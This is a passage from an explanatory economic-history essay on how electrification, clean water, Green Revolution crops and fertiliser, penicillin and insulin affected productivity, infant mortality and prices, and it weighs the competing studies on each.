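| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

By 1919 motors supplied more than half of factory power, yet output per hour had grown by only 12% over the previous ten years. It grew by 72% in the next ten. Factories in 1929 made 64% more than in 1919 with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) shows a smaller but still clear change over a longer period, with output per hour growing 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards.

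The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer", which offered it as a precedent for the slow payoff from computers. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts that only 3% of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century, about twenty years after the light bulb was invented. In 1900, there was little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

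David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay in electrifying factories to old plants that still worked. Suppose a steam-driven plant makes a unit for $9 in wages, materials and upkeep. A new electric plant would make it for $7, plus $3 a unit to pay for the building and machines. Because $9 is less than $10, the owner keeps the old plant until it wears out or sales outgrow it. A new competitor would choose electricity, since it would have to pay for a building and machines either way. The investment boom of the 1920s gave many firms a reason to build new plants.

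Several practical obstacles also delayed unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Power companies were small at first, and in 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. Steam turbines and larger networks then made purchased power cheaper, and by 1919 it ran 57% of the capacity. Unit drive could also require five to seven times as much total motor capacity. The machines in a group rarely all work at full load together, so a shared motor can be smaller than their combined peak, but a motor that serves a single machine must handle that machine's peak. The machines themselves needed new designs, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to take a motor.

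David and Wright calculate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital, and this link grew stronger during the 1920s.

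Electricity was one of several common influences. Henry Ford's assembly line was spreading, investment was high, and labour had become much more expensive. Relative to the general price level, industrial workers earned 50% to 70% more per hour after 1920 than ten years before. David and Wright connect this mainly with the end of mass immigration from Europe. Over a million people a year had arrived before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut off the flow. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

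Much of this pay rise came before the jump in productivity, so workers' share of the gains from electric motors can't explain all of it. Expensive labour may instead have encouraged firms to rebuild their plants. David and Wright think the two changes reinforced each other, which is plausible, but evidence from one decade in one country can't show how much each contributed.

### What electrification did to output, jobs and pay

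Some factories had cheap electricity long before the 1920s, so they can be used to test whether rebuilding had to take so long. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, collected census figures from 1890 to 1940 for 142 industries in 134 urban areas. Hydroelectric plants made the cheapest power, but early lines could not carry it far at a reasonable cost. The benefit of being near a plant seems to have disappeared at about 70 kilometres.

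Some industries, such as flour milling and ice making, used a lot of power even before they had electricity, so cheap electricity was worth more to them. Fiszbein and colleagues compared productivity growth in power-intensive industries with growth in other industries, both in counties near a hydroelectric plant and in counties without one. The estimated effect is how much larger the gap in growth was near a plant than elsewhere. Comparing industries within the same county removes any advantage that a riverside county gave to all its factories.

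By 1900, industries with high power needs near hydroelectric plants had gained 4% in output per worker relative to nearby industries with low needs. The gain reached about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. There was no such gap in 1880, before electricity arrived. Within about ten years, these factories also used more capital per worker and employed people in a wider range of occupations. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries across the whole sample, as most earlier researchers had, the gains did not appear until 1930.

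They conclude that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable power, not the difficulty of reorganising a factory. Their results are good evidence against the idea that firms needed decades to learn how to use motors. They are weaker evidence about the 1920s, because the method cannot detect gains that every industry made at once. The estimated effect stopped growing in 1920, just as productivity in manufacturing as a whole began to rise quickly. Perhaps cheap power first brought moderate gains to a few places, and rebuilt factories later brought larger gains to the whole country.

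On average, electricity raised both output and employment, though the effect on employment was smaller and less certain. Craftsmen became a smaller part of the workforce and low-skilled production workers a larger one, while professional and technical jobs grew after 1930. Fiszbein and colleagues judge that the new jobs paid less on the whole. The labour share also fell in the industries that gained most, although the estimate is statistically significant only for 1920.

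The effects of cheap electricity depended heavily on firm size. Where firms were small in 1890, output and employment grew substantially, with no significant rise in output per worker until 1940. Where firms were large, output per worker rose at once, but output and employment grew much less. Fiszbein and colleagues think that small firms had to compete and cut their prices, while large ones kept more of the saving by charging further above cost.

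They could not check this directly, because the censuses recorded the value of factory sales, not the quantity. For the same reason, part of the productivity gain among large firms could be profit. A firm that raised its margin would show higher output per worker in dollars even if its workers made no more goods.

Morin (2019), in *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption*, found that cheaper electricity during the Great Depression led concrete plants to use more electrical equipment and fewer workers, without increasing output. Concrete is too heavy to ship far, so each plant depended on local demand. Job losses were worse in counties where the Depression was more severe, which makes sense because lower prices do little to raise sales when few people are building.

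Evidence from individual factories is rare for this period. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, found some in reports that North Carolina's labour department published between 1905 and 1926. Factories that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Their average wages rose, but skilled workers gained more than others, and labour's share of income fell. Higher average pay seems at odds with the lower-paid jobs that Fiszbein and colleagues describe. The results may differ because they used industry averages for large urban areas, while Damron followed factories in one southern state.

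### Electricity at home and infant deaths

Lewis and Severnini's *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* reports that fewer than 10% of American farm households had electricity in 1930 and nearly all had it by 1960. Besides light, electricity brought refrigerators, easier clothes washing and pumped water, all of which could plausibly protect babies from infection.

*Infant Health, Women's Fertility, and Rural Electrification in the United States, 1930–1960* (Lewis, 2018) compares rural counties that got electricity at different times. Electricity substantially reduced infant deaths but had little effect on the number of children women had. Lewis estimates that it accounts for 15% to 19% of the fall in rural infant mortality between 1930 and 1960.

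In an earlier version of the work, Lewis credited home electrification with a larger share of the decline in infant mortality, 25% to 30%. Deaths fell most in states that burned a lot of coal for heating and cooking, perhaps because modern stoves cleared the smoke from kitchens. They also fell more in states that had invested in teaching mothers about infant care. The published figure is safer to use, but the gap between the versions shows that these shares depend on how the researcher sets up the comparison.

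Higher incomes do not seem to explain the result. Lewis found no sign that local economic growth, migration or better health care was responsible. Lewis and Severnini found that electricity raised farm employment and rural property values in the short run but did little for the rest of the local economy. Families seem to have benefited mainly from better household equipment.

Much of the electricity came from coal, and the smoke killed infants. In *Canary in a Coal Mine*, Clay, Lewis and Severnini (2024) used records of all major coal-fired power plants from 1938 to 1962 to make two kinds of difference-in-differences comparison. They conclude that the plants did substantial harm to health and that the benefits offset only part of it.

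An earlier version from 2016 shows most clearly when the benefits of electricity outweighed the harm from smoke. In counties where few homes had electricity, infant deaths fell and house prices and rents rose when local power plants burned more coal. In counties where almost every home already had electricity, burning more coal raised infant deaths and lowered house prices. This is probably because a new plant let more families connect in the first group of counties but mostly added smoke in the second. As the last homes were connected, more of the country moved into the second group.

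Clay and colleagues suggest that people may demand controls on pollution only once its harm is much larger than the benefits they see. Lewis's estimate of 15% to 19% also leaves out infants who died elsewhere from the smoke of the power plants that supplied the farms. The net effect of electricity on infant deaths was therefore smaller than that range, though nobody has combined the two estimates.

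### How much did clean water do?

Cities began cleaning their water long before most farms had electric pumps. Filtration removes most bacteria by passing water through beds of sand, and chlorination kills bacteria with a small dose of chlorine. American cities adopted these methods in different years, so researchers can check whether deaths in a city fell when its water became cleaner.

Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in total mortality in major cities in the early twentieth century, three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality and nearly two-thirds of the fall in child mortality. The Population Reference Bureau, which reported the findings, said urban death rates fell by 30% between 1900 and 1940. Cutler and Miller also estimated that clean water returned more than $23 for each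 dollar spent and cost about $500 for each year of life saved.

These numbers became the standard account, but Cutler and Miller published an erratum correcting how they had converted their regression estimates into shares of the decline. The regressions used the logarithm of mortality, and log changes differ a lot from percentage changes when the changes are large. A 50% fall, for instance, is a log change of −0.69.

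In *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later reported that Cutler and Miller had copied 79 of 410 infant death counts incorrectly. Correcting this and other errors cut the estimated effect of water filtration on infant mortality by two-thirds.

*Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022) extends the test to 25 cities between 1900 and 1940 and to other measures, such as sewage treatment and limits on bacteria in milk. The first version, in 2018, concluded that none of the measures had contributed substantially to the fall in total or infant mortality. The published version finds that filtration reduced infant mortality by 11% to 12% and that none of the other measures, including chlorination, had a detectable effect.

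A 12% cut in infant deaths is useful but small compared with the whole decline. Suppose infant deaths in a city fell from 150 to 50 per 1,000 births. A filter that cut them by 12% would save 18 infants per 1,000 births if installed at the start of the decline and about 7 if installed at the end. That is between 7% and 18% of the fall, far less than three-quarters.

In their 2022 comment, Cutler and Miller accept some of the corrections and agree that the effect on infants is smaller than they first thought. They still attribute 38% of the fall in total mortality to filtration, down from 43% in their original estimate, so the two sides continue to disagree about deaths at all ages.

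If death rates fell by 30% and filtration caused 38% of that fall, then filtration lowered the urban death rate by about 11%. That looks high, because it is as large as the effect Anderson and colleagues find for infants alone, and dirty water is especially dangerous to babies. But typhoid, which also spreads through water, killed many adults, so the figure is possible.

The claim that filtration saved infants' lives has survived the dispute, and filtration was probably still a good investment. Even if the benefit were only a third of the original estimate, each dollar would have returned more than $7. The evidence for chlorination is much weaker than it seemed in 2005, though a modest effect could be hard to detect in 25 cities whose death rates were falling for other reasons. Manchester also fits a smaller effect, since infant deaths there stayed high for years after the water improved.

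If clean water contributed less to the fall in urban deaths, other causes must have contributed more. Anderson and colleagues suggest better living conditions and nutrition, which higher pay and cheaper goods could have made more affordable. They reached this explanation by elimination, did not test it, and call it "an educated guess". Nobody has yet shown how much of the fall came from the rising productivity of American factories and farms.

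## Synthetic fertiliser, high-yield crops and child survival

The link between farm productivity and survival is easier to trace in poorer countries after 1960, because new crops reached different places at different times. These crops needed a lot of nitrogen, which synthetic fertiliser could supply. Fritz Haber demonstrated the process for making it in a laboratory in 1909, and the German chemical company BASF opened the first factory in 1913, but high-yield wheat and rice reached Asian farmers only in 1965 and 1966. Infant deaths then fell faster where the new crops spread faster, though the fertiliser also polluted water.

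### Ammonia from air

Plants need nitrogen to make proteins. Air is 78% nitrogen, but the two atoms in each molecule hold together so tightly that plants can't use it. Farmers had relied on manure, on crops such as beans and clover whose roots house nitrogen-fixing bacteria, and on nitrate from Chile. Haber combined nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, which factories can turn into fertiliser:

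N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction runs both ways. Four molecules of gas become two, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction also gives off heat, so low temperatures favour ammonia, but cool gas reacts far too slowly. The usual compromise is about 200 atmospheres and 400 to 500°C, with an iron catalyst to speed up the reaction. Only about 15% of the gas becomes ammonia on each pass, so the plant cools the mixture until the ammonia turns liquid, drains it off and recycles the remaining gas.

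Carl Bosch, a chemist at BASF, made ammonia synthesis work on an industrial scale. Hot hydrogen seeped into the steel of his first reactors and weakened it until they burst. He solved the problem by lining the reactors with soft iron and making small holes in the outer shell to let the hydrogen escape.

Most of the energy used to make ammonia goes into obtaining hydrogen. The first plants got it from coke and steam, and used more than 100 gigajoules for each tonne of ammonia. Later plants used natural gas, which contains much more hydrogen. In the 1960s engineers began to build very large plants whose compressors ran on steam from the plant's own waste heat. The best plants now need less than 30 gigajoules a tonne, and the theoretical minimum is about 21. At a constant energy price of $3 a gigajoule, the energy cost of a tonne would have fallen from over $300 to under $90.

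### Shorter plants

Cheap nitrogen was of limited use to farmers who grew traditional wheat and rice, because these tall plants tended to topple over before harvest when heavily fertilised. Breeders solved this with semi-dwarf varieties, which had shorter, stiffer stems. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) explain in *Two Blades of Grass* that the new plants could support a heavy head of grain and put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves.

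The high-yield wheat came from a programme that the Rockefeller Foundation funded in Mexico. Its breeders first worked on resistance to the fungal disease leaf rust, then turned to shorter stems in the mid-1950s. Norman Borlaug, the lead scientist, took seeds to India in 1963, and India released two of the varieties in 1965. The rice came from the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, which aid donors set up in 1960. The institute averaged over 2,500 crosses between varieties a year in its early years, while India's national rice programme was making a few dozen a year at that time. The institute released its first major success, IR8, in 1966.

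The *Green Revolution* usually refers to the spread of these high-yield varieties, along with irrigation, fertiliser and pesticides. It happened very quickly in India. *Seasonal effects of water quality* (Brainerd and Menon, 2014) reports that the new seeds covered 4.1% of the country's wheat land in 1966–67 and 30% two years later. Nitrogen fertiliser use nearly doubled over the same period, from about 660,000 to 1.2 million tonnes. By 1977–78 the new wheat covered about two-thirds of the wheat land in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan. India harvested 10 million tonnes of wheat in 1960 and 55 million in 1990.

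Part of the gain came from the new varieties, which typically yielded at least 50% more than the old ones with the same inputs and responded better to extra fertiliser. Most of the delay between the first ammonia factory and the Asian harvests of the late 1960s therefore came from the time needed for plant breeding, at least in the countries that grew wheat and rice.

### Yields, food prices and incomes

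Gollin and colleagues measured how high-yield varieties affected crop yields in 90 developing countries. They compared crops that had a high-yield variety with crops that did not yet have one, or never got one, such as quinoa and taro. Yields in both groups followed the same trend before the first release. Ten years after it, yields of the improved crops were 9% higher than they would otherwise have been, and after 40 years they were 75% higher. The gain built up slowly because farmers adopted the seeds gradually and breeders kept improving them.

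Cereal yields grew about 1.3% a year faster after the first high-yield varieties were released, and cereal prices fell by about 1.1% a year relative to other crops. Together, these changes would have left a farmer's revenue per hectare almost unchanged, which suggests that most of the gain went to people who bought food. The price evidence is weaker than the yield evidence because the price data start in 1966, after the new wheat, rice and maize had been released. Farmers also had to pay for the extra fertiliser, so the two figures do not show exactly how much of the gain reached buyers.

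The research centres gave the new varieties away, and farmers could save seed from their own harvest or get it from a neighbour. Since nobody could keep the technology to themselves, one would expect food to become cheaper. Low prices help city workers and landless labourers but hurt farmers who sell grain and cannot grow the new varieties. The review *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health* cites estimates that the calorie supply would have been 11% to 13% lower without the Green Revolution.

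To estimate how new crop varieties affected incomes, Gollin and colleagues first predicted each country's yield gains based on what it grew before 1965. Their estimates for wheat and cassava imply that new varieties would have raised yields by about 60% by 2010 in a country where wheat made up 60% of the value of food crops and cassava 40%. With 10% wheat and 90% cassava, the gain would have been only about 26%. The average across all the countries was 44%. They then checked whether countries with larger predicted gains grew richer, giving more weight to the gains where more people worked in farming.

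Countries that had specialised in wheat, rice and maize began to pull ahead of the others around 1975. Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have left income per head in the developing world 17%, or $1,273, lower in 2010. Without any Green Revolution it would have been 51% lower, though they call that scenario somewhat implausible because someone else would probably have bred similar crops later.

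In Gollin and colleagues' account, better crops could double a country's income mainly because fewer people were needed to grow food, so workers moved to jobs where they produced more. They illustrate this with a country where 70% of people farm and each worker outside farming produces three times as much as a farmer. A 10% rise in yields would then raise income per head by about 13%. This assumes that former farmers become as productive as existing non-farm workers, but the productivity gap is smaller when researchers compare workers with similar characteristics. About a fifth of the overall income gain came from lower birth rates, which left fewer children for each working-age adult to support.

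The size of the income effect is disputed. Another study with a similar design found no gain in national income, and found that the new crops shifted activity from manufacturing to farming. This could happen in a country that trades freely, because it can export the extra food and so has a reason to keep people in farming. The evidence that yields rose is much stronger than the evidence that national incomes doubled.

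### Infant deaths

Von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, studied about 600,000 children born between 1961 and 2000 in rural areas of 37 developing countries. The data come from household surveys that asked women when each of their children was born and whether the child had survived. The main analysis includes only mothers who had never moved, so that the researchers knew where each child was born.

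Nobody had recorded which villages planted the new seeds, so the researchers predicted how widely each area used them. They combined maps of what farmers grew in each area with national figures for the share of each crop under modern varieties. For example, if an area planted 60% wheat and 40% millet, and modern varieties covered half of the country's wheat and a tenth of its millet, the predicted share for the area would be 34% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%). In India, where district records exist, the predictions matched actual planting fairly well.

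The researchers then compared changes in infant deaths within each country. In an area where the predicted share rose 17 percentage points more than the national trend, infant mortality fell by an extra 1.3 percentage points, or 13 deaths per 1,000 births. They estimate that modern varieties reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points over the whole period. The rate in their sample fell from 18% in the early 1960s to 8% in the late 1990s, so the new crops would account for a quarter to a half of the decline. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* translates the estimate into 3 to 6 million infant deaths averted each year by 2000.

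That total depends on applying the sample's average effect to the whole developing world. Almost three-quarters of the births in the sample were in Africa, and the effect was about three times as large in South Asia as in Africa. When the researchers added Cambodia and the Philippines to the South Asian countries, the combined effect was close to zero and statistically uncertain.

The main result held when the researchers allowed for distance from cities and the coast, and when they replaced each country's own planting figures with those of its neighbours. When they compared only siblings, the estimate for all children was smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero, though the estimate for boys remained statistically significant.

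The benefit was larger for poor families. When modern varieties covered another 10% of the cropland, infant mortality fell by about 1 percentage point among children of farm labourers and 0.7 points among other children. The effect also tended to be larger far from big cities, where a good local harvest lowers food prices more. Both patterns fit with cheaper food saving lives, although remote areas also differ in many other ways.

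Boys gained more than girls in most regions. Girls clearly benefited only in countries where their school enrolment was closer to that of boys, which may mean that families elsewhere gave the extra food to their sons. Another possible explanation is that baby boys are biologically more fragile, and the data cannot separate the two.

The method probably misses some of the benefit, because it removes changes that affected a whole country in the same year. If a good harvest in one province made food cheaper nationwide, the estimate leaves out the benefit to children in other provinces.

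Studies of single countries also link high-yield crops to lower infant mortality. Fenske, Mirza and Kala (2018) note that Indian wheat yields rose from 0.86 to 2.79 tonnes per hectare between 1960 and 2000, while infant mortality fell from 164 to 67 per 1,000 births. In the published version of the study, with Prashant Bharadwaj, they found that the new crops had contributed to the fall. In *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an association between these varieties and lower infant mortality in rural China from 1954 to 1987, even when the famine years around 1960 are excluded. The difference was small, about 0.14 percentage points between counties with average land for the crops and those with notably better land.

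### Where the gains came late

Sub-Saharan Africa gained later and less than Asia, largely because of the crops its farmers grew. The table gives the year the first high-yield variety was released and Gollin and colleagues' estimate of the extra yield growth that followed.

| Crop | First release | Extra yield growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1965 | 1.4 |
| Maize | 1966 | 1.4 |
| Rice | 1966 | 1.2 |
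| Barley | 1979 | 1.0 |
| Millet | 1982 | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Sorghum | 1983 | 0.6 |
| Cassava | 1984 | 0.7 |
| Yams | 1990 | 0.6 (not significant) |

Breeders in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so the new research centres could start from excellent plants and good knowledge of their genes. African farmers depended more on cassava, millet and sorghum, which mattered little to rich countries, so breeders had to do much more of the basic research first. Scattered evidence suggests that the share of African cropland under modern varieties grew as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades.

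Von der Goltz and colleagues calculate that infant mortality in sub-Saharan Africa would fall by 31% from its 2010 level of 65 per 1,000 if modern crop varieties spread as widely there as in South Asia. They use the average effect for all 37 countries. Their separate estimate for sub-Saharan Africa is not statistically significant and is about a third as large, implying a fall of only about 10%. The African effect is clearer for boys, so some benefit is likely, but 31% looks optimistic.

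### Fertiliser in the water

Indian farmers used almost nine times as much synthetic fertiliser in 2003–04 as in the early 1960s, partly because the government subsidised it heavily. Some of it washed into rivers and wells. Brainerd and Menon matched water records from 1978 to 2005 with health surveys of Indian children. They counted how many of seven fertiliser components, such as nitrates and phosphates, exceeded American limits for drinking water in the month each child was conceived.

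Brainerd and Menon used the planting calendar as an instrumental variable because monitors may be placed where children are already unhealthy, so comparing polluted and cleaner states directly would mislead. Farmers apply fertiliser early in the season, and northern states plant mostly wheat in winter while southern and eastern states plant mostly rice in summer. Two children conceived in the same month in different states could therefore be exposed to quite different levels of pollution.

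A 10% rise in the fertiliser measure increased infant mortality by 4.6%. At the sample's average rate, that would be about 3 more deaths per 1,000 births. Most of the extra deaths came in the first month of life. Surviving children were also slightly lighter for their age. The harm was largest among the children of poor, uneducated rural women.

These estimates are less certain than they look. The water data cover whole states, so they are a poor measure of what any particular mother drank. The method also assumes that the planting season affects babies only through the water, but women do more than half of India's farm work, and heavy work at planting time could itself harm an early pregnancy. Brainerd and Menon found no sign that the planting calendar was linked to disease, diet or access to prenatal care, which rules out some other explanations but not heavy farm work.

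The damage does not cancel the gains that von der Goltz and colleagues found. They compared deaths in places that adopted the new crops faster or slower, so their estimate already includes harm from local pollution, but it would miss deaths downstream. A country could also have kept much of the extra grain while using less fertiliser than the subsidies encouraged.

### Chronic disease in later life

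The economists Sheetal Sekhri and Gauri Kartini Shastry linked early-life exposure to the new crops with more chronic disease among Indian adults. Diet is a likely reason, since the Green Revolution increased the calories and fat that people ate. Better child survival could also explain some of the difference, if frail children who would once have died in infancy grew up to be less healthy adults.

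Gollin and colleagues found that death rates between the ages of 15 and 60 fell in countries where yields rose more, but the result is only marginally significant. It is compatible with the finding on chronic disease, because people can live with illnesses such as diabetes for decades. Infant deaths would have fallen within a year of a better harvest, while much of the chronic disease could not have appeared until around the turn of the century. A child born in 1968, when the new wheat was spreading across northern India, turned 40 in 2008.

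## Penicillin and insulin: cheaper production with different prices

Companies can often control the supply of a medicine, unlike the supply of high-yield seeds, which no company controlled. Manufacturers make both penicillin and modern insulin very cheaply by growing microbes in tanks. The price the US Army paid for penicillin fell from as much as $20 per 100,000 units to under 2 cents in about twelve years, while the American price of Humalog, a widely used insulin, rose fifteenfold in twenty years.

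### How penicillin became cheap

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in London in 1928, when a mould killed the bacteria on one of his culture plates, but he could not make it in useful amounts. A team at Oxford later showed that it cured infections. In 1941 two members of the team, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, took the mould to the United States to look for manufacturers.

The mould grew on the surface of a liquid, so making more penicillin meant filling more flasks. Researchers at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised yields by feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making. *The Discovery of Penicillin* adds that a mouldy cantaloupe from a market gave them a strain that produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's.

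The new strain also grew well submerged in a deep tank. Operators pumped sterile air through the liquid and stirred it, so the mould could grow throughout the tank instead of only at the surface. American companies already had experience with this kind of production. Pfizer had used a different mould since 1919 to make citric acid for food and soft drinks, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* recounts.

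Two federal agencies coordinated the wartime penicillin work of more than twenty companies, which shared technical information to an unusual degree. Spending on penicillin plants had passed $20 million by 1945, according to a 1945 book in the National Library of Medicine's collection. The War Production Board authorised the building and let companies write off part of the cost quickly, which reduced their early tax bills. The Army took 85% of American output in 1944, giving the companies a reliable customer. Production rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 7,052 billion in 1945, according to HistoryNet.

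The table uses figures from *Certification of Antibiotics* (Welch, 1956), an article by the head of antibiotics at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The last column shows value divided by weight.

| Year | Penicillin produced (pounds) | Value at manufacturers' prices | Value per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 29 | $3 million | about $103,000 |
| 1951 | 636,000 | $137 million | $215 |
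| 1953 | 756,000 | $58 million | $77 |
| 1954 | 860,000 | $63 million | $73 |

Better production explains most of the fall in penicillin's price before 1951. The price then dropped by almost two-thirds in two years, which was too sudden for better production to explain, and Welch attributes it to keen competition. By late 1955 the Army was paying 5 cents for 300,000 units, and the glass vial cost more than the drug inside it. Competition also drove companies out. Twenty American firms had made penicillin during the war, but only nine were still making it by 1956.

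Broad-spectrum antibiotics, which work against a wider range of bacteria, came from the same industry but stayed expensive. By Welch's figures, the usual daily dose cost about 75 cents at manufacturers' prices in 1954. Costello (1966), in *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry*, attributed the high prices to patents on the new drugs, the makers' refusal to sell in bulk to other firms, and collusion among five major sellers. The Federal Trade Commission brought charges, which the companies denied. Pfizer's president told Time that his company had never fixed prices. Some of the price difference from penicillin may reflect higher production costs, but penicillin makers had no comparable way to keep competitors out.

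### What penicillin did to deaths in Italy

Penicillin reached Italy through international aid in 1945 and 1946, when supplies were short and a black market flourished. Regular supply began in 1947, and patients could get the drug free if a doctor requested it. Alsan, Atella and colleagues (2019) used the 1947 date to measure the drug's effect in *Technological Progress and Health Convergence*.

A study of death records for 18 Italian regions from 1924 to 1955 used a difference-in-differences method to compare 15 causes of death that penicillin could treat with 79 that it could not, before and after 1947. Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends until 1947. Afterwards, the average rate for the treatable causes fell by 0.27 per 1,000 people more than the rate for the other causes, a 58% reduction from its pre-1947 average of 0.47.

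The gap between regions also narrowed. Death rates from these diseases fell by 61% in the regions where they had killed the most people, compared with 55% elsewhere. The regional spread in death rates from treatable diseases shrank by 68%, which accounts for about 40% of the narrowing of the regional gap in death rates from all causes. Penicillin did not depend on pipes or sewers, which Italy had built first in wealthier places. As late as the 1950s, only 52% of private houses had drinkable running water.

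People saved from pneumonia eventually die of something else, which raises deaths in the comparison group and exaggerates penicillin's benefit. Alsan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with data only up to 1950, before many survivors would have died of other diseases. The estimate fell to about 0.12 per 1,000, or a quarter of the earlier death rate. They treat this as a lower bound because penicillin was still spreading.

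The end of the war is harder to rule out as an explanation. The results were similar without the years 1943 to 1945, and the effect was slightly larger in regions that had suffered less from the fighting. But the causes of death used for comparison were mostly non-infectious, and better food after the war would have protected people from pneumonia more than from cancer. An older study of Finland and Sweden found no such dramatic effect from penicillin. The drug cures several of these infections directly, so a large effect in Italy is plausible, but the 58% figure probably includes some of the country's general recovery.

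### Insulin from microbes

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar from the blood into cells, and can die within days without injections. Many people with type 2 diabetes need it too. For about sixty years manufacturers extracted insulin from the pancreases of slaughtered pigs and cattle. In the 1980s they began to make human insulin by inserting its gene into bacteria or yeast, growing the microbes in tanks and purifying the insulin. Companies later altered the molecule to make *analogues*, which act faster or last longer than human insulin.

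*The insulin market reaches 100* puts the production cost of human insulin at $2.28 to $3.37 for a vial of 1,000 units. *Estimated Sustainable Cost-Based Prices for Diabetes Medicines* (Barber, Gotham and colleagues, 2024) estimates what insulin would sell for in a competitive market by taking the prices of bulk ingredients in international trade records and adding filling, packaging, transport, tax and a profit. By this estimate, a year of treatment with a long-acting and a rapid-acting insulin analogue could cost as little as $111, including reusable pens and needles. The estimate has no separate item for research or clinical trials, although the makers of the older analogues have had many years of sales to recover those costs.

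American prices were far higher. A vial of Humalog, a rapid-acting analogue, went from $21 in 1999 to $322 in 2019, and rival companies raised their prices in step. Older human insulin stayed much cheaper, at $25 a vial at Walmart. Human insulin is effective, but patients have to follow a more rigid schedule and run a greater risk of dangerously low blood sugar.

*Comparing Insulin Prices in the United States to Other Countries* (Mulcahy and Schwam, 2024) compares American prices in 2022 with those in 33 other countries, mostly rich ones. Manufacturers' list prices were 9.7 times as high in the United States, but manufacturers paid back most of the difference in rebates. After rebates, American prices were 2.3 times as high.

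### Why cheaper insulin did not lower American prices

Three companies, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi, control more than 90% of the world insulin market. Barber and colleagues cite an estimate that only about ten manufacturers are independent. Most patents on the insulin molecules have expired, but companies have filed more than 70 further patents in the United States on aspects of glargine, a long-acting analogue, such as its formulation. One company abandoned an approved copy of glargine after a patent suit. Injection pens have even more active patents than the drugs, so a new maker may need to develop its own pen as well as its own insulin.

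Copying insulin is also harder than copying a tablet. A *biosimilar*, a near-copy of a medicine made by living cells, needs a new line of cells and a manufacturing process that yields a very similar molecule. Regulators often also required a large clinical trial, though the FDA has since relaxed this for insulin. The FDA announced a new approval route for biosimilar insulins in 2020. In 2021 it approved the first biosimilar insulin that pharmacists could substitute for the original, almost forty years after insulin from engineered microbes went on sale.

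Rebates pushed list prices up. American insurers use *pharmacy benefit managers*, companies that help decide which drugs a plan covers, and manufacturers pay rebates to get their drugs covered. If a manufacturer lists a vial at $100 and pays a $20 rebate, it keeps $80. If it raises the list price to $300 and pays a $225 rebate, it keeps only $75, but the benefit manager has a larger rebate to share with the insurer. A patient who must pay the first part of her medical bills herself is then charged $300 instead of $100.

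*The Changing Insulin Affordability Landscape*, a US health department report (Murphy, Smith and colleagues, 2026), gives sales figures that fit this pattern. For four leading insulin products, sales at list prices rose from $13.0 billion in 2012 to $27.0 billion in 2019, while sales after rebates and discounts fell from $8.1 billion to $5.0 billion. The manufacturers' share of each list-price dollar fell from 62 cents to 19 cents. Some of the rest went to government programmes through compulsory discounts. Insurers may have used part of their share to hold down premiums, which would have spread the gain among all their customers while people who needed insulin paid more at the pharmacy.

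### Rationing

Some patients used less insulin because of its cost. *Out-of-pocket expenses and rationing of insulin and diabetes supplies* describes a 2022 web survey of 1,008 people in many countries. In the previous year, 19.5% of respondents had rationed insulin. The share was 34.2% among those without health coverage and 56% among those in low-income countries. The survey did not use a random sample, and people with trouble paying may have been more likely to answer.

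That problem is worse in *Patient-reported affordability of insulin and diabetes supplies*, a survey in Utah three years after the state capped what insured patients pay. Half the respondents had cut back or changed their insulin because of cost, and 30% had taken smaller doses. But only 3.5% of those invited took part. The results show that rationing continued under the cap, but they don't establish how common it was. Neither survey measured how many people became ill or died as a result.

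### What brought the price down

In 2021 Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a voluntary scheme in which plans could cap patients' payments for certain insulins at $35 a month. An evaluation found that patients used more insulin and took it more regularly. Congress made the cap compulsory in 2023. KFF's *Out-of-Pocket Costs for Insulin Among People with Medicare Decreased by Half* (2026) reports that patients without low-income subsidies paid an average of $25 per prescription in 2024, down from $54 in 2020. Medicare plans pay the rest of the drug's price, which the cap does not limit, so premiums may rise.

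List prices for insulin fell after the three big manufacturers announced large cuts in March 2023. By January 2024 Sanofi had cut the list price of Lantus, its brand of glargine, by 78%, and Lilly had cut that of Humalog by 70%. Public anger and new competitors contributed, but Murphy and colleagues emphasise a change to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Manufacturers owe Medicaid a rebate that grows when a drug's price rises faster than inflation. Until the end of 2023 the rebate could not exceed the drug's average price. After Congress removed that limit, a company that had raised its price for years could have owed more on a vial than it received if it had not cut the price.

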